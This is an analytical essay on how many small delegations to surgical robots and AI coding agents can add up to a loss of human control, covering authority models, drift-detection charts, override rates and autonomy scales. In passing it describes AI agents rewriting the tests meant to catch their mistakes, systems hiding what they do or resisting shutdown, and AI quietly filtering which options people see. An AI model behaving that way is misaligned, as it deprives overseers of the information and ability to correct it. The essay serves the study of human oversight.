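# Detecting When Small Delegations Add Up to a Transfer of Control

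## What it means to delegate a task and to keep control

Delegation means giving a person or machine the job of carrying out, checking or deciding something on one's behalf. Every organisation depends on it. People often delegate to machines in small steps. Each step can look harmless, yet together the steps can transfer control to the machine without anyone having decided to transfer it. The people overseeing the machine then have to judge whether they still control the job while making a series of decisions that are each sensible.

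Over the years, a surgeon might adopt one machine after another for the same operation. First a robotic arm holds the camera that shows her the inside of the body. Then a powered tool steadies her hand. Later a robot cuts along a plan that she has approved, while she watches. Finally, software also proposes the plan, and she approves it. This surgeon is a composite, but machines exist for every step. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) traces such machines back to 1993, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared AESOP, an arm that positions the camera. The paper also lists TMINI, a handheld tool for knee surgery that compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand, and TSolution One, which mills bone for a knee or hip implant while the surgeon looks on. A prostate robot called Mona Lisa proposes a biopsy plan, which the doctor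 can change.

At which step did the surgeon stop being in control?

A software team can go through much the same sequence in a few months. An AI agent drafts code, and a programmer reads it before using it. Then the agent runs the tests that show whether the code works. Then it merges its own changes into the shared version of the program that everyone else builds on. Finally it picks the next job from the list of things to fix. Somebody agreed to each of these steps, probably because the step before had gone well.

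### Surgical robots and AI agents

A surgical robot uses motors and a computer to hold or move surgical instruments. Most are less independent than people assume. Lee and colleagues describe the da Vinci system as entirely controlled by the surgeon, with no task performed automatically. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a page for the public, says this kind of device is "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control. Yet FDA's *Product Classification* has an entry for orthopedic systems that plan and execute surgical movements "under user supervision". Supervising is different from controlling each movement, and a surgeon can move from one to the other within a single series of patients. *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, an article from the European society of cataract surgeons (ESCRS), describes ten robotic cases from October 2025. The surgeon fully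 controlled the robot in five and combined control with supervision in the other five.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines an AI agent as a general-purpose AI that can make plans, complete multi-step tasks and act on its environment, for example by creating files or passing tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a coding agent as a loop in which a model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action until the task ends. Unlike a bone-milling robot, which follows a programmed sequence, a coding agent works out its steps as it goes, and it may rewrite the tests that are supposed to catch its mistakes.

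### Control, authority and where to draw the line

A subtask is a part of a larger job that someone can delegate separately, such as cutting one vessel or writing one software test. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a job, and so affects who must answer for the result. Subtasks are easy to count, but the number a machine has doesn't show how authority and responsibility have been assigned.

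Control is the ability to notice what is happening, judge it, and change the outcome in time, and it requires all three. A surgeon who sees the cutter drift and knows the drift is dangerous, but cannot stop it before it reaches a nerve, does not have control. Neither does a programmer who has a working stop button but cannot tell good code from bad. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways.

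*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which depends partly on a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Two of the paper's points matter for small delegations. First, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, as when a hospital's robot breaks down and nobody on duty can finish the operation by hand. Second, control always belongs to somebody at some level. In the paper's example of a delivery company, the company sets the routes and the driver handles the truck, so each controls something different.

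The implanted defibrillator is a harder case. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, point out that it senses, decides and acts on the patient for years with no clinician in the loop. A doctor can reprogram the device at the next visit but cannot veto a particular shock, so whether the doctor is in control depends on whether we mean control of each shock or of the treatment as a whole.

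Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority is effective power over the decision, whoever holds that right. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built a model around this distinction. At the last step of the operation, the surgeon has all the formal authority, since nothing happens until she approves the plan. But if she approves every plan because she has no time to work out an alternative, real authority over the plan has passed to the software, even though the paperwork looks the same as before. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes a subtler version, which he calls agenda control. The AI shapes which options people see, even though it has no vote, and people never learn of the options it left out.

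A control threshold is a stated point beyond which the overseer no longer controls the whole job. Somebody has to state it because no single step is obviously the one where control is lost. The surgeon might say that she has control as long as she can stop the robot before it does harm, recognise a bad plan, and finish the operation by hand. A software team might require that, before any change reaches customers, a person has watched it work and can explain what it does.

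A line like the surgeon's makes the question about the operation answerable. The camera arm doesn't threaten her control, because she sees at once when the view is wrong and can take the camera back. The steadying tool alters her movements, but she sees the result as it happens. With automatic cutting, her control depends on whether she can spot a deviation and stop the cutter early enough. When software proposes the plan, the stop button is much less useful, because a robot can follow a poor plan perfectly. To stay in control at that step, she needs a fair idea of what she would have planned herself. One surgeon can therefore be in control while another using the same robot is not, so a description of the machine alone is not enough to determine who is in control.

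### Doing the work, checking it and deciding what to do

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the delegation of AI research to AI agents into executing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions. A technical report on autonomy in medical equipment, summarised in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, similarly divides a device's functions into generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. Generating and selecting options are both parts of making a decision.

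Everyday language does not clearly distinguish delegating a task from giving up control. In *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, more than two-thirds of respondents believed that the robot could perform most or all of the surgery. The question did not say whether "performed" meant physical help or independent decision-making, so it is unclear which respondents had in mind. With current spine robots, the surgeon still decides whether to operate and verifies the result.

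The amount of execution a machine does is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor guide to control. An architect controls a building without laying any bricks, because she chose the design and can inspect the work against it. If she hands inspection to someone else, she knows only what the inspector tells her. If she gives up the design too, even a flawless inspection shows only that the building matches someone else's design.

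Ferris and Bonilla give the most concrete account of what happens when people delegate the checking. Using two interviews and six months of project records, they studied an operator without formal software training who used coding agents to build a live platform for a healthcare practice, including scheduling and payroll. Agents wrote the code and did much of the technical review. The operator approved the approach before work began, tried the results in a private test copy, and decided what went into the project's permanent rules and what went live. The agents could not reach live data. Measured by lines of code, she had delegated almost everything, but she could still judge whether a page or a workflow behaved as she intended.

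The failures occurred in parts of the system that the operator could see only through other software. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so missing checks were left out of the total. In the worst incident, a monitor classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations. The operator kept formal authority over releases throughout, but some of the reports she received were weaker evidence than they appeared. She began deliberately recreating failures to see whether the tests would catch them. This is a single case, described by someone who helped build the system, so it cannot show how often such failures happen. It does show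 that a person can keep the final decision but lose the information needed to make it well.

There is less evidence about delegating decisions, so the case depends more on argument. Pistillo and colleagues call this kind of delegation a "step change" in risk. They argue that once agents set research priorities, people may lose sight of which goals the agents are pursuing and why, as well as how they pursue them. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary software team. If its agent chooses the next job, the team can carefully check every finished job and never find out which jobs the agent passed over. Pistillo and colleagues are mostly describing a future risk, since they also report that people at the leading companies still set the broad direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

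The amount of work delegated still matters. Ferris and Bonilla cite a programmer who reported that a week's code changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. Hardly anyone can read that much carefully, so past a certain volume, delegating the work pushes people into delegating the checking too, even if they didn't mean to. Reversibility also matters, as Tomašev and colleagues stress. A team can usually undo a merge, but a surgeon cannot put bone back, so a single badly supervised cut can do lasting harm even if she controls the rest of the operation.

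### Control that a system takes and control that people give away

In writing about AI, "loss of control" usually suggests a system that works against its instructions. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this active loss of control, in which the system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions and their oversight weakens. This can happen because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to follow, or because people trust the system and nobody requires them to check it.

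Small delegations are a form of passive loss of control, which has received much less attention than the active form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) focuses on active scenarios and sets passive ones apart in a footnote. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) assesses only systems that seek power.

The passive kind requires only a series of reasonable choices under some pressure, not a hostile machine. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that AI will replace human managers "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority" but because firms that hold back will lose money. Boudreaux similarly says in the RAND interview that thousands or millions of reasonable delegations can add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon turned this idea into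 a mathematical model in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026) and used it to propose ways to measure the change.

Definitions of control based on ability are hard to apply to people who could check but have stopped doing so. The surgeon who no longer watches the screen can still intervene in principle, but she will not notice the drift in time, so she does not have control unless something prompts her to look. An approval record will not show this, because careful and careless approvals leave the same entry.

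The two kinds of loss can make each other worse. Pistillo and colleagues worry that a company which has delegated its reviews and decisions would give a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, far more opportunity to do damage. Investigators look for a disobedient system by examining the system itself, but to detect a gradual transfer of control they also have to examine the people around the system, including what those people look at, what they are able to judge, and when they last said no.

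### What surgery can and cannot teach

Surgery offers evidence that software mostly lacks. Engineers have scales for grading how much a surgical robot does by itself. The FDA also publishes records of the devices it clears, which Lee and colleagues used for their survey. Pistillo and colleagues complain that AI companies, in contrast, choose what to disclose and each use their own measures. Human skill is also easier to test in surgery, because a surgeon who hands over a task has normally done it by hand, and researchers can check whether she still can.

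Surgeons have already gradually accepted some autonomy in their machines. Gumbs and colleagues list lasers that reshape the cornea, robots that mill bone, and machines that deliver planned radiation to the brain, all under supervision. They write that the profession accepted such autonomy "without ever naming it as such". The machines are in use, but Gumbs and colleagues have a reason to stress the lack of names, since they are promoting their own scheme for grading operating rooms.

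The comparison is weaker on speed and numbers. New surgical robots arrive over years, and each treats one patient at a time. According to figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, the share of AI research work led by AI at the AI company Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026, with about 30,000 agents working at any one time. Management researchers use "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. Tomašev and colleagues say that somebody needs to work out how many AI agents one person can effectively oversee.

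An operation also has a licensed person who is responsible for it. All participants interviewed for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected the surgeon to be physically present even if the robot carried out the surgical actions. That may change as machines do more. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* raises the possibility that responsibility will spread across clinicians, hospitals, manufacturers and software developers. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* ties responsibility to meaningful control over the device, and warns of "responsibility gaps" in which nobody is left to answer a moral claim. Software has no general equivalent of the surgeon's licence.

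Unlike a surgeon, the operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case also had no earlier skill to lose or fall back on, because she could not have built her platform without the agents. Evidence about surgeons who get out of practice therefore applies much more directly to experienced programmers than to people like her.

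## Theory of how small delegations add up

### How an overseer loses decisions she has the right to make

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain how a boss can keep all her original rights and still decide less and less. Their model is about companies and doesn't include machines, but it requires only two parties, one of whom can overrule the other.

A principal hires an agent to look for a project. The candidates look identical until someone investigates them. One is best for the principal and one is best for the agent, and these may be the same project. Each party learns either what every candidate is worth or nothing at all. The principal learns the values with probability E, and the agent with probability e. The agent then makes a proposal, which the principal can accept or overrule.

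If the principal knows what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent knows, she approves whatever he proposes. If neither knows, no project is chosen. An agent with no formal authority therefore still decides with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the principal knows what the projects are worth and e is the probability that the agent does.

The principal approves a proposal she cannot judge because her alternatives are worse. Refusing gets her nothing, and picking a project at random has a negative expected value because at least one candidate in the model is bad enough to outweigh the good ones. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where B is the value of her own favourite and α, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, measures how well the agent's choice suits her. In the simplest version, α is the probability that the two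 favourites coincide. Approving is rational even if α is 0.1 and she expects only a tenth of what her own favourite would give her, so her approval is very weak evidence that the proposal was good.

This result holds only if the agent's preferred project benefits the principal on average. If it doesn't, a surgeon who cannot judge a plan may do better to call off the operation. Aghion and Tirole describe a related exception in a footnote. If one of the plausible projects would harm the principal, and the agent can prove which one it is, she can withhold approval until he has ruled it out. Her veto protects her from the worst project, though she still doesn't choose which one goes ahead. A software team does something similar when it refuses to merge code that fails its tests, provided the agent hasn't rewritten the tests to suit the code.

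The principal also chooses how much to investigate, and she has less reason to investigate when the agent is better. In the model, the benefit of a little more checking is proportional to (1 − αe)B. If the agent knows the projects 90% of the time (e = 0.9), raising α from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers 1 − αe from 0.55 to 0.145. The benefit of more checking therefore falls by almost three-quarters as the agent's proposals come to suit her better. She sensibly checks less, so E falls without anyone becoming lazy.

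Urgency has the same effect. When delay is harmful, the principal stops investigating sooner, and if α is high enough she doesn't investigate at all. An agent who expects the principal to leave him alone puts in more effort, and Aghion and Tirole find that, for this reason, a firm always gains by overloading its managers somewhat. Warnings about lost control that rely on this model therefore need to account for the possibility that the principal may be better off with less of it.

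### An overseer with forty hours a week

Suppose an overseer works 40 hours a week and takes 2 hours to check one task fully, so she can check 20 tasks a week. If she has n tasks a week, with n at least 20, and picks the ones to check at random, then E = 20/n. Suppose also that the agent knows what it is doing 90% of the time, so e = 0.9. Aghion and Tirole model overload similarly. The principal's burden in their model depends on the total attention she gives, so if e stays fixed, the attention each subordinate gets is inversely proportional to the number of subordinates.

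| Tasks a week | Overseer decides | Agent decides | Rise from the previous task, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 0% | – |
| 21 | 95.2% | 4.3% | 4.3 |
| 22 | 90.9% | 8.2% | 3.9 |
| 30 | 66.7% | 30.0% | 2.1 |
| 45 | 44.4% | 50.0% | 0.9 |
| 46 | 43.5% | 50.9% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 20.0% | 72.0% | 0.2 |

In the cases missing from each row, neither of them knows enough to decide. The agent decides exactly half of the cases at 45 tasks and most from the 46th on, yet the 46th task raises its share by only 0.87 of a percentage point. A manager who assigned that task could truthfully say it hardly changed anything.

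The example keeps e fixed for simplicity, but in the model e rises as E falls, because an agent who expects the principal to overrule him has little reason to investigate. If we set e to 0.9(1 − E) instead, the agent's majority arrives at the 79th task and no single task adds more than about 1.3 points. The numbers change a lot, but the steps get even smaller. For software, a fixed e is probably more realistic, since a coding agent doesn't put in less effort because it expects a reviewer to reject its work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about this kind of theory. It argues that the vocabulary of delegation carries over to AI, but not the assumption that the agent has interests of its own, which it replaces with misalignment and gradual drift in behaviour.

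Random checking is a more doubtful assumption. A sensible overseer checks the riskiest tasks. If she can recognise the 20 that could do most of the harm, she can still decide all of those when there are 100 tasks and the agent decides 72% of them. Counting cases then overstates how much control she has lost. It can also understate the loss if the work gets harder and she can no longer learn what she needs from a two-hour check.

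### Comparing with the last step or with the start

Suppose the organisation has a rule that raises an alarm whenever the agent's share of decisions rises by 5 percentage points or more over the previous step. In the example, the largest step, from 20 tasks to 21, adds only 4.3 points, so the agent's share climbs towards 90% without an alarm. If the rule instead compared the share with a fixed baseline, recorded when there were 20 tasks, it would raise an alarm at the 22nd task. Comparison with the previous step is used in practice, and predicate creep in medical devices is one result.

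The baseline alarm fires early, at 22 tasks, when the overseer still decides 91% of the cases. It shows that the overseer's share of decisions has changed since the start, but not that the change matters. The rule would then fire at every later step, and people would be tempted to silence it or reset the baseline to the current level. If they reset it each time, they would again be comparing with the recent past, but in bigger steps.

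Real measurements are also noisy. Suppose the organisation estimates the agent's share each month from a sample of 40 decisions. Even if the true share stays at 30%, the estimate will rise by 5 points or more from one month to the next about a third of the time. The previous-step rule, which misses the real drift in the example, would then often raise false alarms.

Engineers who watch for slow drift in manufacturing use a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small changes over time. The chart keeps a running total

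S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

and raises an alarm when S(t) is above h. Here x(t) is the latest change in the direction that worries us, and k is an allowance that comes off every time. The total starts at zero and never goes below it, so a long quiet spell cannot cancel out a later rise.

In the example, let x(t) be the number of percentage points that task t adds to the agent's share. With k = 1, the alarm comes at the 22nd task if h = 5 and at the 31st if h = 20. With k = 3 and h = 5, it never comes. The total reaches 3 and then falls, because from the 26th task on each rise is smaller than the allowance k.

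A low k catches slower drift but lets more noise accumulate into false alarms. A high h prevents false alarms but delays the warning. Whoever sets k and h has to decide whether false alarms or late warnings do more harm. If x(t) measures steps, a series of delegations that always stays below k will never set off the alarm. If x(t) measures the distance from a fixed baseline instead, any lasting rise larger than k eventually pushes the total past h.

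### Whether any single step can be the threshold

Detecting a shift in control is easier than saying when the overseer has lost control of the whole job, because of an old philosophical puzzle. Adding one grain of sand cannot turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that no number of added grains could. Likewise, if an overseer has control after delegating 20 tasks, and delegating one more cannot end that control, then she still has control after delegating 21, and even 10,000. Anyone who rejects this conclusion seems to have to name the task that made the difference, and any choice looks arbitrary.

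Measurement solves part of the puzzle, because the 46th task makes a difference of 0.87 points and such differences add up. But the example still has no natural point at which control is lost. The overseer decides fewer than half of the cases from the 41st task on. The agent decides more cases than she does from the 43rd, and more than half of them from the 46th. Any of these thresholds could define lost control, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one.

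An organisation can still set a line by convention inside the vague zone. Many countries set the voting age at 18, though nobody believes that people's judgement suddenly improves at that age. They need a line, several nearby ages would do equally well, and a fixed age works better than judging each voter separately. A voting age of 4 or 60 would still be indefensible. An organisation could similarly set a limit of 35 tasks without claiming that the 36th is special. Where a mistake would be irreversible, as in surgery, it has reason to set the line at the cautious end of the zone.

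The same reasoning that made the convention necessary can be used to weaken it. Once the limit is 35, somebody will point out that 36 is hardly any different. That is true, but it will be equally true of 37, so a manager who raises the limit for this reason once has no reason to refuse the next time. A limit set by convention only works if people don't accept "it's just one more" as a reason to move it.

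### Control without deciding every case

Counting a person's decisions is not enough to measure her control. Someone who sets a thermostat controls the temperature, even though she almost never decides when the heating comes on. Philosophers who write about "meaningful human control" use two conditions, tracking and tracing, that don't depend on how many decisions a person makes.

In Baum and colleagues' account, a system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour would change with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. It meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in designing or operating it understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for what it does.

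Their running example is the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Some of her reasons are close to a single action, such as wanting to send this reply. Others are distant, such as keeping unpublished work confidential or protecting the group's standing with its collaborators. A system can follow the close reasons perfectly and miss the distant ones. Baum and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work on self-driving cars, in which a car may brake and merge correctly every time but ignore the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

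Step-by-step review can therefore miss a transfer of control even when the reviewer reads everything. Suppose the research head's agent gradually turns down more students and accepts more journalists. Each refusal is polite and has a plausible reason, so none looks wrong by itself. Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing each action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing overall patterns may come too late to prevent the harm. They want people to decide, before the agent starts, what rules and values it should follow and when it should ask a human, and to revise those decisions after inspecting what it did.

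One way to test the tracking condition is to change the reason and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, the research head could tell the agent that a project has become confidential and then read the next fifty replies that mention it. This test assumes that she can put her reasons into words and that people agree on whose reasons count. In a hospital, the surgeon, the patient and the manager may want different things. The tracing condition can fail without any new delegation. For example, it may lapse the day the only engineer who understood the agent leaves the company.

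Chin and colleagues give a more detailed account of how people lose control by degrees. They think control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; the ability to set and change goals; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and parts whose goals fit the overall goal. Each can fail partially. A measurement may arrive late or be too coarse, an intervention may come at the wrong time, or a group may lose the ability to set goals in one area but keep it in others.

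On this account, the forty-hour overseer mainly lacks capacity. Her judgment is as good as ever and her stop button works, but she has more tasks than she can check. Chin and colleagues describe a similar problem in courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, although no machine has taken control there. The account helps in finding a remedy, because a second reviewer would help the overseer but would not help a team that has lost the ability to change its goals. It is less useful for measurement, because Chin and colleagues leave it to context, and to whoever sets a goal, to determine what counts as achieving it reliably. Two people could therefore apply the account to the same team and disagree about whether the team is in control.

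### Machines that join the group that decides

Moon and Boudreaux model groups instead of a single overseer, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. In this theory, a decisive coalition is a set of members who decide the outcome if they agree, whatever the others want. The coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if it lost any one member. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

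In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten possible trios. If an AI system takes over one seat, only four of the trios are all human. If AI takes a second seat, one all-human trio remains. If it takes a third, none remain, and the three AI members can outvote the two people. The minimal coalition has three members throughout, so tracking only its size would not reveal the change. The largest fall, from ten all-human trios to four, comes with the first seat, when people still hold four of the five.

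The committee could also keep all five human seats and let software choose which proposals reach it. All ten possible three-member groups would still be entirely human, but the software would exercise what Boudreaux calls agenda control. To detect this, someone has to look at the proposals the software did not pass on.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state of the erosion, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This is an extreme concentration of power, but a human junta would have the same structure, so the structure alone doesn't show that machines hold the power. It also doesn't show that the situation is permanent. Boudreaux gives further reasons to expect permanence in the RAND interview: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing systems from so many institutions would be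 costly. These are empirical claims that the mathematics cannot settle. The model also needs a clear list of who decides and by what rule. A committee has such a list, but a software team may not if the agent's influence comes from having written the only draft.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this worry to whole economies, cultures and states. They argue that these systems serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought to run. A state that depends on its citizens' labour has a reason to look after them. If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens, even though everyone can still vote. Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI anyway. A loss of human influence in one area can also spread to others,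 as when powerful businesses influence a government.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an example of formal authority surviving a transfer of control. A company's board tries to go against its AI system's advice, and the share price plummets because the system had the better strategy. The board can take back decisions, as the forty-hour overseer can by spending two hours on each, but the company loses a lot of value each time it does, so having enough time to check would not restore the board's control.

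However, people can depend on machines without being disempowered. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. People often delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, similarly holds that deferring to an AI is not in itself disempowering or even a problem.

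*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about who would end up with power. It argues that even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own the capital and receive the income from it, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. This would lead to extreme inequality among humans rather than the disempowerment of everyone. According to the notes, presidents and company heads would also lose power only if the AI were misaligned, because otherwise these few people could ask truthful AI assistants what was coming and agree to prevent it. The notes give, as a guess with no calculation behind it, that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

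The dispute depends largely on what "aligned" means. An AI system could do exactly what each customer asks while the customers ask for things that hurt them collectively. The notes describe a different case, in which the AI systems are misaligned but do not seek power. About twenty AI companies compete, people let the systems pursue aims of their own some of the time, most people choose assistants that play down the risks, and warnings are ignored. The dispute may make no practical difference to people who own little, since they lose influence either way. It does matter for detecting a transfer of control, because decisions that seem to have moved to a machine may have moved to the company that owns it.

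The notes also argue that handing decisions to competent, well-aligned AI could be very good, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. The first point is hard to object to in general, and Aghion and Tirole's principal also sometimes gains by losing control. The second assumes that people will notice the problem, but an organisation that compares each step only with the one before may get no warning, even if it has years to respond.

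Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas in history people have organised, fought over new technologies and changed their course. The same objection applies to the forty-hour overseer, who accepts every task she gets. A real overseer might refuse the 30th task or demand a colleague. The table therefore shows what happens if nobody reacts, and it isn't a forecast. Jedlička relies largely on historical analogies, though, which make resistance plausible but don't show that it would come in time.

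### What somebody would have to measure

To apply these theories, someone has to measure how often overseers understand what they approve, how well the agent's choices suit them, and whether they could take the work back. At the scale of whole institutions, even the concept of gradual disempowerment is unsettled. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal definition of it in military systems, and suggests that methods like those of time-series forecasting might then detect it early.

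Boudreaux recommends tracking the override rate, meaning how often people overrule the machine. Aghion and Tirole suggested the same for human subordinates, but warned that an agent who knows the boss will reject his favourite project may never propose it, so a low override rate can hide disagreement.

It can also hide an overseer who has stopped looking. In the forty-hour example, she overrules the agent when both know the options and disagree, which happens with probability Ee(1 − α). If α is 0.8, her override rate falls from about 16% at 22 tasks to under 4% at 100 tasks, because she checks much less. The rate would fall just as far if she stayed at 22 tasks and the agent improved until α was about 0.96. The record of overrides looks the same in both cases, although she has lost most of her control in the first and almost none in the second. To tell them apart, somebody has to test what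 she would catch, for instance by planting known errors in the work.

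## Grading how much a surgical robot does by itself

Override rates and planted errors measure the overseer. Surgical robotics has put more effort into grading the machine, usually by giving the robot a level of autonomy from 0 to 5 based on how much it does without human direction. A hospital could use this level to set a control threshold, for example by allowing robots up to Level 2 and reviewing anything higher. That only works if different people give the same robot the same level, and if the level rises when control shifts from people to the robot.

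### The six levels

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed the best-known scale in a 2017 editorial in *Science Robotics*, adapting it from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues matched the levels to real machines and experiments.

At Level 0 (no autonomy), the robot only reproduces the surgeon's movements. The da Vinci is the standard example. SurgRob's *Autonomy for surgical robots* (2017), a blog post about the editorial, quotes a definition that also includes robots that scale the surgeon's movements, because the result is still the motion she wanted.

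At Level 1 (robot assistance), the robot guides or restricts the surgeon's hand while she keeps continuous control. Surgeons use two such robots, Mako and ROSA, for joint replacement.

At Level 2, task autonomy, the surgeon specifies a task and the robot carries it out. With AquaBeam, the surgeon outlines the prostate on an ultrasound scan, and a robotic water jet removes the tissue. Attanasio and colleagues note that this is the first level at which the machine takes complete control of the instruments, though only for that task and under supervision.

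At Level 3 (conditional autonomy), the robot plans the task, the surgeon approves the plan, and the robot adjusts it as it works. For example, a Level 2 suturing robot needs the surgeon to mark the line of the wound, while a Level 3 robot would find the places for the stitches itself.

At Level 4, high autonomy, the robot plans and carries out a sequence of tasks under supervision. Attanasio and colleagues found this level only in laboratories. In one experiment, a robot had to feel for an artificial tumour hidden in a tissue model, cut it out and seal the wound with glue, all without help from an operator. It removed the tumour successfully half the time.

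Level 5, full autonomy, requires no surgeon. Attanasio and colleagues left it out of their review because they found no relevant surgical robot. Gumbs and colleagues, however, would place the pacemaker at this level "in all but name".

### Four functions instead of one number

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, published the technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 (IEC, 2017) to help manufacturers manage the risks of medical equipment that has some autonomy. The report treats generating, selecting, executing and monitoring options as separate functions. It gives three example methods for grading autonomy (descriptive, binary and weighted) and applies the idea to machines such as a bone-reshaping robot and a leg exoskeleton. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* presents the six-level scale as a simplification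 of this scheme.

Lee and colleagues define their own version of the six levels using the same four functions, which makes it possible to see what the simplification loses. Their definitions divide the work like this:

| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Executes | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| 1 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's help | Surgeon, with the robot's help |
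| 2 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 3 | Robot | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 4 | Robot | Robot, if the surgeon approves | Robot | Robot |
| 5 | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |

If each of the four functions belongs mainly to the surgeon or mainly to the robot, there are 16 ways to divide them. The six levels cover only four of these. The levels are based on the assumption that surgeons hand over execution and monitoring first, then option generation, and then selection.

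Other orders are possible. Planning software could generate and select a plan that the surgeon then carries out by hand. No level would describe this arrangement, even though the software had taken over the decision about what to cut. A scale that starts from the robot's movements is likely to miss this kind of delegation.

Grading the functions separately helps only if nobody adds the grades together. If a manufacturer gave all four functions equal weight, software that generates and selects plans would get the same total as a robot that executes and monitors them. Separately, Lee and colleagues criticize the technical report for concentrating on technical measures and neglecting how surgeons and robots work together.

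### What Lee and colleagues counted

Lee and colleagues wanted to know how autonomous the surgical robots on the American market were. They searched the FDA's clearance records from January 2015 to December 2023 and its database of device identifiers. One researcher screened 37,981 records and reviewed 6,445 full documents, which left 49 distinct robots. The team excluded machines that need no incision, such as radiotherapy robots, and then graded each remaining robot by the most autonomous thing it could do.

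Of the 49 robots, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. The three at Level 3 were the bone-milling TSolution One, the prostate biopsy robot Mona Lisa, and ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants.

Lee and colleagues see a trend towards greater autonomy, citing the new Level 2 robots that have appeared since 2017, but their data support this only weakly. Of the 34 robots first cleared in 2015 or later, 30 (88%) were at Level 1, compared with 12 of the 15 older robots (80%). Two of the three Level 3 robots date from 2011. The comparison is a bit unfair to the newer robots, because an older one was counted only if it had obtained a further clearance since 2015, and the team grouped old versions with the newest. Still, the count doesn't show that new models are more autonomous than old ones.

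Grading a robot by its most autonomous function also puts very different machines at the same level. Level 2 includes both Senhance, a keyhole surgery system whose automated features include moving the camera, and AquaBeam, which removes part of an organ.

Reviews published in 2026 still rely on this count. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (Petrella and Rizzo, 2026), for example, repeats the figure of 86% at Level 1. The evidence on newer machines is less complete, and some of the best comes from dentistry. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (Jorba‐Garcia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists ten robots for placing dental implants, four at Level 1 and six at Level 2. The ten include two research systems and one expected in 2027. The only one listed with FDA approval, Yomi, is at Level 1, while four of the five with Chinese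 approval are at Level 2. American records alone therefore understate how much autonomy is in use elsewhere.

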